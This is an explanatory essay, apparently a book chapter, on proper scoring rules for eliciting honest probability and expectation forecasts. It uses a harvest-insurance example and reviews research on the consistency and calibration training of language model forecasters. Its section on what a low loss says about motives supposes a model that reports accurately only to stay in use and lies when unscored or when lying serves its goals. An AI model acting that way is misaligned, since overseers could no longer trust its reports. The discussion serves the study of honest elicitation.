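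*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) gives a short proof that also covers several ratios with the same denominator, such as the expected losses of wheat and barley given the same drought. It shows that a misreport worsens the expected score by E[s] times the gap between the curve and its tangent. When s is the drought indicator, E[s] is P(B), which is the factor of 0.2 in the harvest example. Gneiting and Brehmer both assume that s is always positive. An indicator can be zero, but the proof that the ratio is the best report only needs s to have a positive average.

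This also explains what happens when a grader weights errors by the outcome. If she multiplies the score by a weight w, the best report becomes E[w·X] / E[w]. In the earlier example of percentage errors, the weight was 1/X², which pulled the report down to 0.084. If the insurer instead weights each error by the size of the loss, because expensive years matter most to her, the best report is E[X²] / E[X], or about 0.42. This more than doubles the number the predictor should give her, even if she only meant to ask for more care about bad years.

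### Grading only the disasters

An indicator is an extreme weight, and people often apply one without realising it. Suppose the insurer asks for the overall expected loss to price ordinary harvest insurance, but checks the forecast only after a drought because nobody complains in other years. She is then rewarding the predictor with the called-off score. A predictor that understands this will report 0.5 instead of 0.18, and her premiums will be nearly three times what they should be.

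The problem remains even if the forecasters are honest and don't know how the insurer will grade them. In drought years, a forecaster who said 0.18 earns 0.1476 on average under the quadratic reward, while an alarmist who always says 0.5 earns 0.25. If the insurer renews the contract of whoever scored better, she will keep the alarmist and drop the forecaster who said 0.18.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) argues that this is how the public usually judges forecasts. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the media celebrated economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior skill. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Prosecutors had tried them for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015, but the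 official's reduced sentence of two years stood.

To show the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity made up of a signal and a larger amount of noise, and compared three forecasters over 10,000 cases. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and the size of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution and always predicted its average of 0. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. They scored the point forecasts with squared error and the full probability distributions with the logarithmic score. Lower scores are better throughout the table.

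| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% | Logarithmic, all cases | Logarithmic, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all cases, the extremist's squared error was about ten times that of the perfect forecaster, but among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored best on both measures. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong compared with the noise, the perfect forecaster scored best even among the extreme cases. The danger is therefore greatest in fields where even the best forecasters can predict little, such as seismology and macroeconomics.

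They found the same reversal in real forecasts of the American economy from 1985 to 2011. One of their models predicted each quarter's growth from the previous two quarters, and a more flexible version allowed the relationship and the volatility to drift over time. They scored both with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores for the question "will the value be at most z?" over every possible z. For forecasts of current-quarter growth, the flexible model scored 0.292 over the whole period and the simple one 0.330 (lower is better). Among the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the simple model was slightly ahead, at 0.654 to 0.659. Its lead in those quarters was much larger on the logarithmic score, at 1.626 to 2.016. When they scored only the quarters of high inflation, all four models they tested seemed to forecast inflation better four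 quarters ahead than for the current quarter. More recent information should make a forecast better, so this result is a good reason to distrust scoring only the quarters with a particular outcome.

A forecaster who reports a whole probability distribution has the same incentive. If the grader multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by multiplying its true probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to add up to 1. In the harvest example, a predictor scored only in drought years does best by giving the four states probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and so claiming to be certain of a drought.

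Selecting cases by their outcome causes the problem, so the simplest remedy is to grade every forecast, including those for uneventful years. The insurer can also safely group cases by forecast, for example by collecting all the years in which the forecast was 0.18 and checking whether losses averaged about 0.18.

If she wants to emphasise extreme outcomes, Lerch and colleagues recommend that she ask for a full distribution and use a score designed to stay proper. One option is to keep the continuous ranked probability score but count only high values of z. This score still takes ordinary cases into account, because it penalises a forecaster who gave a high probability to an extreme outcome that didn't happen. In the simulation, when only values of z above the threshold for the top 5% counted, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. For single-number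 forecasts, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the usual scores to emphasise extremes.

In simulated tests, such weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary scores at identifying the better of two forecasters. If no observation reaches the threshold, some of them favour whichever forecaster gave the extreme region less probability, even if that forecaster was wrong.

The insurer can also openly ask, "How much will farmers lose if there is a drought?" This is a sensible question, and the right way to score the answer is to grade it only in drought years. But that score doesn't measure whether the predictor can tell when a drought is likely. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) makes this point about scores that judge a forecast distribution only through its conditional version. Two predictors who both report 0.5 get the same called-off score in every year, even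 if one expects a drought every summer and the other expects one per century. If the difference matters to the insurer, she also has to score the probability of a drought.

### Conditions the predictor considers impossible

If the predictor is certain that there will be no drought, so that P(B) = 0, it expects a reward of zero from a called-off score whatever it reports, and the rule elicits nothing. Asking two questions doesn't help, because the honest answers for E[X·I_B] and P(B) are both 0, and 0/0 is undefined. Even if the insurer considers a drought quite likely, the predictor has no reason to think about the question, because its expected reward is calculated from its own probability of a drought, not the insurer's.

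Theorists disagree about what coherence should require when P(B) = 0. Schervish and colleagues hold that any value of E[X|B] is then coherent, even one outside the range of X. They reason that someone who is certain there will be no drought thinks the called-off bet I_B · (X − p) is worth nothing whatever the price p, and so would accept it at every price. They see no point in calling one of those prices incoherent.

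*Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) follows a stricter principle from de Finetti's later work, which counts only the cases in which at least one of the conditions holds. Suppose a predictor gives a heavy loss a probability of 0.9 and a light loss a probability of 0.7 given a drought, although the two can't both happen. Someone who bought both called-off tickets at these prices would pay 1.6 for a payout of at most 1. The buyer would lose at least 0.6 in every drought, so the forecasts are incoherent on the stricter definition. They are coherent by themselves on the looser one, because the buyer gets a refund if there is no drought.

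Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that the link between coherence and scores still holds under the stricter definition. In the example, a rival who says 0.65 and 0.35 has a lower total squared error in every drought and the same score of zero otherwise. A grader can therefore reject some answers about a condition that the predictor considers impossible. But many coherent answers remain, and the predictor expects a score of zero from all of them, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer one to another.

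## Asking for probabilities with indicator variables

The expectation of an indicator is the probability of its event, so the insurer can use any of the rules so far to ask for a probability by replacing X with an indicator. Let A be the event of a heavy loss, in which farmers lose more than 0.4 of the harvest, and let I_A be its indicator.

The quadratic reward becomes 2q · I_A − q². The predictor's expected reward is 0.32q − q², which is highest at q = 0.16, the predictor's probability of a heavy loss. The same substitution in the called-off score gives I_B · (2q · I_A − q²). Its expected value is 0.24q − 0.2q², which is highest at q = 0.6, the predictor's probability of a heavy loss given a drought. If she instead writes 2q · I_A · I_B − q², the expected reward is 0.24q − q², and the best report is 0.12, the predictor's probability that a drought and a heavy loss both happen.

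| Reward | What it elicits | Harvest value |
|---|---|---|
| 2q · I_A − q² | P(A) | 0.16 |
| 2q · I_B − q² | P(B) | 0.2 |
| 2q · I_A · I_B − q² | P(A and B) | 0.12 |
| I_B · (2q · I_A − q²) | P(A\|B) | 0.6 |
| (1 − I_B) · (2q · I_A − q²) | P(A\|not B) | 0.05 |
| I_A · (2q · I_B − q²) | P(B\|A) | 0.75 |

The last row swaps the two indicators, so it asks for the probability of a drought given a heavy loss. That probability is 0.75, while the probability of a heavy loss given a drought is 0.6. An insurer who wants to know what fraction of her heavy-loss years will be drought years needs 0.75, and she will get the wrong number if she cancels the score based on the wrong event.

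### From single probabilities to a whole distribution

She can also ask several questions at once and give the predictor the sum of the rewards. Suppose she divides the possible losses into four bins: up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, and above 0.6. Each bin has its own indicator and quadratic reward. The honest answers are 0.76, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.12.

Adding the rewards keeps honesty optimal, as it did when she asked three questions about a drought, because each answer affects only its own part of the expected total. The events don't have to be independent, and here they aren't, since the loss must fall in exactly one bin. *True answers from AI* uses the same argument when it adds up the rewards for all the questions in the AI's message.

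The insurer has to pay the total itself. If she instead paid a fixed bonus for any total above 0.95, honest answers would never earn it, because their highest possible total is 2 × 0.76 − 0.6 = 0.92. A predictor that claimed to be certain of a loss below 0.1 would have a 0.76 probability of scoring 1 and winning the bonus.

For a set of bins, the total reward is twice the probability given to the bin that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all the answers. This equals 1 minus the score that Brier proposed in 1950. The insurer could instead ask how likely farmers are to lose more than the thresholds 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The honest answers are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, and subtracting neighbouring answers recovers the bin probabilities.

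Bins and thresholds carry the same information, but the threshold score penalizes a near miss less than a bad one. Suppose farmers lose 0.70. A forecaster who was certain of a loss between 0.3 and 0.6 scores −1 on the bins and 2 on the thresholds. One who was certain of a loss below 0.1 also scores −1 on the bins, but 0 on the thresholds. As more thresholds are added, the threshold score becomes the continuous ranked probability score that Lerch and colleagues used for economic forecasts.

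To get the distribution of losses in a drought, the insurer multiplies the whole sum by I_B. The honest answers for the four bins are then 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.6.

### Why the variance takes two questions

An insurer setting reserves also needs to know how much losses might vary. The usual measure is the *variance*, the average squared distance between X and its expectation, which equals E[X²] − E[X]². She can elicit both expectations by adding the quadratic reward for X to the quadratic reward for X². The honest reports are 0.18 and about 0.0761, which give a variance of about 0.0437. If she cancels both rewards when there is no drought, the honest reports are 0.5 and 0.31, and the variance given a drought is 0.06.

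No scoring rule can elicit the variance directly as a single number, although that would be simpler. If a rule could, reporting 0 would have to score higher than any other report when X is 0, because a predictor certain of that outcome has a variance of 0. The same would be true when X is 1. But a predictor that considers 0 and 1 equally likely has a variance of 0.25, and it would still report 0, because that report scores highest in both cases and therefore on average.

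The same argument applies to any summary of a predictor's beliefs. If two sets of beliefs have the same best report, every mixture of them must have it too. The expectation meets this condition, because mixing two sets of beliefs that both have an expectation of 0.18 gives a set with the same expectation.

The predictor can still report the variance directly, as long as it also reports the expectation. If it reports an expectation m and a variance v, the grader can score v + m² as a report of E[X²]. Each pair (m, v) corresponds to exactly one pair of reports about X and X², so the honest report is still the only optimal one. Statisticians call this the *revelation principle*.

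The insurer can give the two rewards any positive weights, and a predictor free to report any two numbers will still be honest. The weights matter if the predictor can't report what it believes. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* discusses models restricted to a Poisson distribution, a distribution for counts whose variance always equals its mean. Suppose the true mean is 2 and the true variance is 6, so E[X²] is 10. If only the mean counts, the model settles on a variance of 2. If only E[X²] counts, it settles on about 2.7, which is closer to the true value. In the paper's simulations, the best estimate of the target often came from giving one of the questions no weight.

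### Other summaries that fail alone

Gneiting shows that a single report is enough for expectations, ratios of expectations and *quantiles*, which are values that X stays below with a given probability. He also shows that, as with variance, a single report is not enough for *Expected Shortfall*, a popular measure of financial risk that he calls conditional value-at-risk. This is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. In the harvest example, the worst 20% consists of the heavy drought losses (probability 0.12), the heavy losses without a drought (0.04) and half of the light drought losses (0.04). The average loss over these cases is 0.556.

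Mixing beliefs also shows why asking for one number fails here. This example uses the worst 50% of cases to keep the arithmetic simple. A predictor certain of a loss of 0.5 has an Expected Shortfall of 0.5, and so does one that assigns probability 0.25 to a total loss and 0.75 to no loss. But an even mixture of their beliefs has an Expected Shortfall of 0.625.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that Expected Shortfall can be elicited together with *Value at Risk*, the quantile where the worst cases begin. In the harvest example, Value at Risk is a loss of 0.20. Two other researchers had conjectured that a summary that can't be elicited alone could be elicited as part of a group only if the group, like the mean and variance, could be converted into summaries that can each be elicited alone. Fissler and Ziegel's proof refuted this conjecture.

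The pair works because Expected Shortfall is the lowest value of an ordinary expectation. For a threshold v, let T be v plus five times the amount by which X exceeds v, counting zero if it doesn't. (The factor is five because 1 / 0.2 = 5.) The expectation of T is lowest when v is the Value at Risk, and there it equals the Expected Shortfall. In the harvest example it is 0.58 at v = 0.08, 0.556 at v = 0.20 and 0.612 at v = 0.48. The insurer can therefore ask for v and e, both between 0 and 1, and pay

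2(2 − e)(2 − T) − (2 − e)².

Since 2 − e is always positive, the expected reward is higher when the expectation of T is lower, so the predictor reports the true Value at Risk as v. With that v, the reward is the quadratic reward for 2 − T with a report of 2 − e, so the best e is the expectation of T, which equals the Expected Shortfall at this v. Unlike the rewards for the bins, this reward can't be split into a separate score for each report.

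The *mode*, the value where a distribution peaks, also fails for a quantity on a continuous scale, even though it passes the mixture test. Suppose a predictor shifts one millionth of its probability to a very narrow spike away from the old mode. If the spike is narrow enough, it becomes the new peak, so the best report has to move there. But such a small change in beliefs barely changes the expected reward of any report, so the old and new modes must have had almost the same expected reward before the change. Since the spike can be as improbable as we like, no rule with bounded rewards can make the old mode strictly better.

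| Summary | Is one report enough? | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation, quantile, ratio of expectations | Yes | |
| Variance | No | E[X] and E[X²] |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | No | E[X], E[X²] and E[X³] |
| Expected Shortfall | No | The pair with Value at Risk |
| Mode on a continuous scale | No | Probabilities of narrow bins |

An insurer who hasn't decided which summary of the distribution she needs can elicit the probability of each bin and later use those probabilities to approximate any summary.

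### Checks that need no outcome

The laws of probability connect many of these answers, so the insurer can test them in March, long before the harvest:

- The probability of a drought with a heavy loss should be P(A|B) · P(B), and 0.6 × 0.2 is indeed 0.12.
- The bins should sum to 1, as 0.76, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.12 do.
- P(A) should be the average of its conditional values, weighted by the probabilities of drought and no drought: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16.
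- A higher threshold should never have a higher probability. The answers for 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 were 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12.
- For a quantity between 0 and 1, E[X²] should lie between E[X]² and E[X].

A predictor that has coherent beliefs and maximises its expected reward passes all of these checks. A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong.

De Finetti's betting argument can be used to measure how incoherent a set of answers is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat each stated probability as a price and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.0111 per unit staked by buying the two parts and selling the whole.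 This number is also the smallest d for which changing each answer by at most d can make the whole set coherent.

### How language models do on the checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into an automated test. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a language model write logically related versions, and asked each forecaster every question separately. They ran ten checks, each with 500 groups of questions. A forecaster failed on a group if its answers were at least as inconsistent, by a betting measure, as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each of four checks. It also shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores across all the forecasters they compared.

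| Check | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, market | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A\|B) · P(B) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) as a weighted average | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the weighted average barely predicted it. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation may arise because better models do better on both the check and accuracy.

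Newer models do much better on some checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models ever gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Three, including Claude Opus 4.6, never did so in English, and the worst, Mistral Large, did so on 10% of the items.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the direct answers of seven recent models match the weighted average. In a typical item, the model reads invented reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the track records of the sources. In separate chats, it gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular source is careful, and the probabilities of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The direct answer differed from the weighted average by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku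 5.5, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. All seven models usually gave probabilities that summed to within 0.02 of 1.

Some of these gaps were noise that averaging would reduce. Potash asked some of the questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings, so asking Gemini the same question repeatedly would not fix the problem.

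Forecasting real events is harder, because a model may find different evidence each time. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about real events and logically related variants. The average squared violation was 0.047 for an event and its opposite, and 0.224 for sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The probabilities for such a set typically added up to almost 0.5 above or below 1. The sums in Potash's test were much closer to 1, probably because his models were given all the evidence.

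Models also gave more consistent probabilities when they could see their other answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put 30 groups of related forecasting questions to three models. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the groups and Gemma 4 in only one. Andrews and Sarkar found that the inconsistency of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 ranges of a stock's return in one message. When they asked one question at a time, the model became less consistent if the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

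An insurer should therefore ask for the answers together if she wants to use them together, but separately if she wants to test the predictor. A model that can see its earlier answers can use arithmetic to make the next one fit, so she learns less from a passed check about how it reached any of them.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

A predictor that knows nothing about the district could give 0.5 for P(A), P(B), P(A|B) and P(A|not B), and 0.25 for P(A and B). These answers pass every check that applies to them. But if the beliefs in the harvest table are accurate, the average quadratic reward for the P(A) answer is −0.09, compared with 0.0256 for a report of 0.16. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that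 every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

A failed check is more informative than a passed one, because if the direct answer and the weighted average are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth. In Potash's test, direct answers far from the weighted average had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those near it, depending on the model. But the user still has to work out which answer to trust. When the two were far apart, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

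Making the answers consistent also doesn't necessarily improve the one that matters. Suppose a predictor gives A a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, and the insurer corrects these to 0.6 and 0.4. By de Finetti's theorem, some correction lowers the total squared penalty whether or not A happens, and this one does. If A happens, the total falls from 0.34 to 0.32, but the penalty on A rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove such contradictions. This made its forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

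Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing inconsistencies in GPT-5.1's forecasts. A language model with no special training removed every violation when it reconciled the answers, but it made the Brier score 4% worse. They then trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the check, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the evidence in the reasoning rather than from consistency.

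Training on real outcomes doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on how events turned out and then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks. Violations fell by 15% overall on the betting measure, but the model became less consistent about events and their opposites. A model can also be well *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and still contradict itself. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models whose confidence looked well calibrated were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

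## Scoring a predictor that never learns the outcome

The insurer needs to know the outcome to compute the reward, though not to check the answers for consistency. Someone has to find out how much of the harvest farmers lost, but it doesn't have to be the predictor or the insurer.

### Who has to observe what

The predictor has to know the question and the scoring rule before it reports, but it doesn't need to observe anything afterwards. The grader has to see the report and the outcome. The insurer only has to see the report, since she sets her premiums before anyone knows the outcome. A condition makes the grader's job easier, because under the called-off score the grader has to check every year whether there was a drought but only has to measure the losses in drought years.

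The predictor also has to believe that the grader will compute the reward from the real outcome. Some doubt about this can be harmless. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 30% chance that the insurer will lose the paperwork and never compute the reward. This lowers its expected reward by 30% for every report, so reporting 0.18 is still best.

Other doubts do change the report. Suppose the predictor expects that heavy losses from a drought would bankrupt the insurer, so that the reward would never be computed. Then only the other three states in the harvest table count, and the best report is the average loss over those states, 0.096 / 0.88, or about 0.11. Suppose instead that the predictor sees a one-in-ten chance that a loss adjuster will write down 0.5 without visiting the fields. Its best report is then 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.212. The rule elicits the predictor's expectation of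 the number the grader will put into the formula, conditional on the grader using the formula.

### Scoring only some of the reports

Inspecting fields is expensive. If the insurer asks about 200 districts, she might roll a ten-sided die for each one and send an adjuster only when it shows a 1. Let S be the event that she scores a district. The reward is then I_S · (2qX − q²), which is the called-off score with S as the condition, so the best report is E[X|S]. Because the die is independent of the harvest, this equals E[X], and the predictor should report the same number as if she inspected every district. The expected penalty for a misreport is a tenth as large, however. Armstrong's erasure, which counts only the messages that a random process hides from readers, is a selection of this kind.

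She must keep the result of the roll from the predictor until it has reported. If the predictor knew which districts she would inspect, its reports on the others would not affect its expected score, so it would have no reason to report on them honestly.

Selection causes more trouble when it depends on the outcome. Suppose a seed company is testing a new wheat, and A is the event that the wheat raises yields. The predictor gives A a probability of 0.2. The insurer can score the report only if the company publishes its results, which happens with probability 0.9 if the wheat raises yields and 0.3 if it doesn't. A published success then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a published failure 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The predictor's best report is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. This is its probability that the wheat raises yields given that the company publishes, and it is more than twice the predictor's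 actual probability of A.

If the insurer knows the publication rates, she can recover the predictor's probability of success from its report. A report of 0.43 means odds of 3 to 4. The company is three times as likely to publish a success as a failure, so she divides the odds by three and gets 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. Alternatively, she can divide the score by 0.9 for a published success and by 0.3 for a published failure. By the rule for ratios of expectations, the best report is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. Both methods require the predictor to assume the same publication rates as she does. It would be safer to have the company agree before the trial to disclose the result whatever it is.

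Timing can bias the selection too. The question "Will the government declare a drought by 31 December?" can be settled as "yes" in any month, but as "no" only at the end of the year. If the insurer pays for the settled questions in July and ignores the rest, every question she scores has the answer "yes", and the predictor does best to report 1. Training a model on recently settled questions can introduce the same bias.

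### When the report decides who gets checked

The grader may also want to check some reports more often than others, or to reward the unchecked ones as well. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a teacher who lets students report their own exam scores and can retest only some of them. The students want high grades. The teacher might give the retested students the quadratic reward and the others whatever score they reported. If she retests half of the class, a student who scores 0.4 on average and reports q expects a grade of 0.5 × (0.8q − q²) + 0.5q, which is highest at q = 0.9. Meir and colleagues prove that under this rule, honest reporting maximizes a student's expected grade only if the teacher retests everyone.

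Their solution applies the scoring rule to the average over the retested and unretested cases. In the simplest version, the teacher retests each student with a probability equal to the score he reports. A student who gets s on the retest receives 2s − 0.75, and a student who escapes the retest receives q + 0.25. Neither payment is a proper score by itself. But if t is the student's true average, his expected grade is

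q(2t − 0.75) + (1 − q)(q + 0.25) = 0.25 + 2qt − q²,

which is the quadratic reward plus a constant. The student in the example now expects 0.41 if he reports 0.4 and 0.16 if he reports 0.9.

The insurer could use a similar scheme with even simpler payments, inspecting a district with probability q, paying 2X − q if she does, and paying nothing otherwise. The predictor's expected reward is again 2qQ − q², where Q is its true expectation. If it honestly reports 0.18, she inspects the district only 18% of the time.

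### Maximisers and learners

So far, we have assumed that the predictor is a maximiser, which can work out its best report even for its first question. A system that learns from reward needs scored cases first, because it has no other way to find out which reports earn more.

A simple learner stores a single number, q. After each harvest, its trainer moves q slightly in the direction that would have increased the reward. The derivative of the quadratic reward with respect to q is 2(X − q), so the trainer might move q a tenth of the way towards the outcome, X. If the learner reports 0.18 and farmers lose 0.70, q rises to 0.232. If they lose 0.08, it falls to 0.17. Over many seasons, q fluctuates around the average loss in the seasons that the trainer scored. If that average is 0.25, the learner ends up reporting about 0.25, while a maximiser convinced the expectation is 0.18 keeps reporting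 0.18.

The learner is never shown a harvest or a score, but anyone who saw q jump from 0.18 to 0.232 could work out that farmers had lost 0.70. Language models have billions of such numbers, and a trainer adjusts them all to make higher-scoring reports more likely. A finished model carries information about the outcomes of its training questions, even though it may never receive the outcomes of the questions its users ask. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version of this process, in which the trainers reward forecasting agents according to what happens and save a new copy of the model after every day of training.

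This information can spoil the forecasts. For example, after 20 training passes over only the season in which farmers lost 0.70, the simple learner reports 0.64. It has learned what happened that year rather than what the insurer should expect next year. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100% after enough passes over the data, and suggests stopping the training early. Memorising the answers is one likely reason for the drift. A model may also know the answers before this training begins. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that settled questions may appear in the text from which the model first learned language. A good score on such questions may only show that the model remembers the answers.

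The trainer also has to choose a reward for answers that contain no readable number. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which uses the squared-error reward −(q − X)², describes two options: −1, the worst possible reward, and −0.25, the reward that a report of 0.5 always gets on a yes-or-no question. If a model honestly reports probability p for an event, its expected reward under p is −p(1 − p). This is never below −0.25, so the model can't gain by giving an unreadable answer. If the trainer gave unreadable answers a reward of 0 instead, the model would maximize its reward by never giving a readable one, because no squared-error reward is above 0.

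### Language models trained with scoring rules

The experiment that combined a bonus for correct answers with a squared-error penalty on confidence is a good test of how well this training works. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A program marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

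They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
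| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that judges confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model's confidence less reliable on the other datasets than it had been before training. The combined reward roughly halved the error there, but the average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the model may still give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another. When they repeated the training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the combined reward gave 72.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for correctness alone.

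The model trained with the combined reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which could have caused the improvement by itself. Writing the same analysis reduced the HotpotQA error of the model trained only on correctness from 0.37 to just 0.34. Skipping the analysis raised the error of the model trained with the combined reward from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

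Forecasting real events is closer to the insurer's problem. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events that had already happened. They hid later information from the model while it forecast, and rewarded it with proper scores based on what had happened. This training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large, on Metaculus questions and on a set of questions built for the study. Xu et al. report a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter model, but caution that it only suggests that a well-designed reward can partly make up for a smaller model. They call for comparing this kind of training with a separate program that corrects the model's confidence, using the same data, model and computing budget for both.

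The quadratic reward can be interpreted as a measure of how useful the model is to people who rely on it. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the model's confidence q is at least some threshold p, which is higher for more cautious users. The user gains 1 − p if he acts on a right answer, loses p if he acts on a wrong one, and gets nothing if he ignores the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that if the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, twice the average gain is 2qC − q², where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so training the model to increase this reward also makes it more useful, on average, to these users.

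Some rewards that look like calibration rewards don't work this way. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points to a published method that penalises the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. This isn't a proper score, so it doesn't necessarily give the model an incentive to be well calibrated. Without the smoothing, it would be the absolute-distance penalty again, and a model with a 70% chance of being right would score best on average by reporting 100% confidence.

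### What a low loss says about motives

The proofs about honest reporting assume that the predictor's goal is to earn reward. Training produces a model whose reports have tended to earn reward, but a low loss doesn't establish that the model's goal is either to earn reward or to be honest.

If a model scores well on new questions that resemble the training questions, its reports on such questions are close to the best predictions it can make from the information it has. This is useful, and it holds whatever the model's motives are. But several kinds of model would give the same reports and so get the same scores. One might aim for the highest expected reward. Another might have acquired the habit of stating its estimates, without having any goal. A third might have some other goal and report accurately because accurate models stay in use. The trainer can't tell these models apart by their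 scores, but they could behave very differently when they can detect that nobody will score a question, or when a false answer would advance their goals.

A report that looks honest may still estimate the wrong quantity. Suppose the loss adjuster always overstates losses by 0.02. A model that learns from his figures will report 0.20 where the true expectation is 0.18. Predicting his figures is the best strategy for the model as long as the trainer uses them to measure losses. She can find the error only by testing the model in districts where she has measured the harvest another way.

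Similarly, a model may report one forecast and act on another. Suppose a company trains a model to manage a farm and also trains it, with a proper score, to forecast the harvest when asked. A low forecasting loss shows that the model can produce good forecasts, but the model might use different numbers when it decides how much to irrigate.

Training may also fail to find the best report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a reward like the one used by Damani and colleagues gives the right incentive for calibration but does not guarantee it, because the data are limited, the optimisation is imperfect, and users may ask kinds of questions that were not in training. It recommends checking calibration separately, on held-out questions. Calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other datasets, which supports this advice.

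### Scoring against an imperfect measurement

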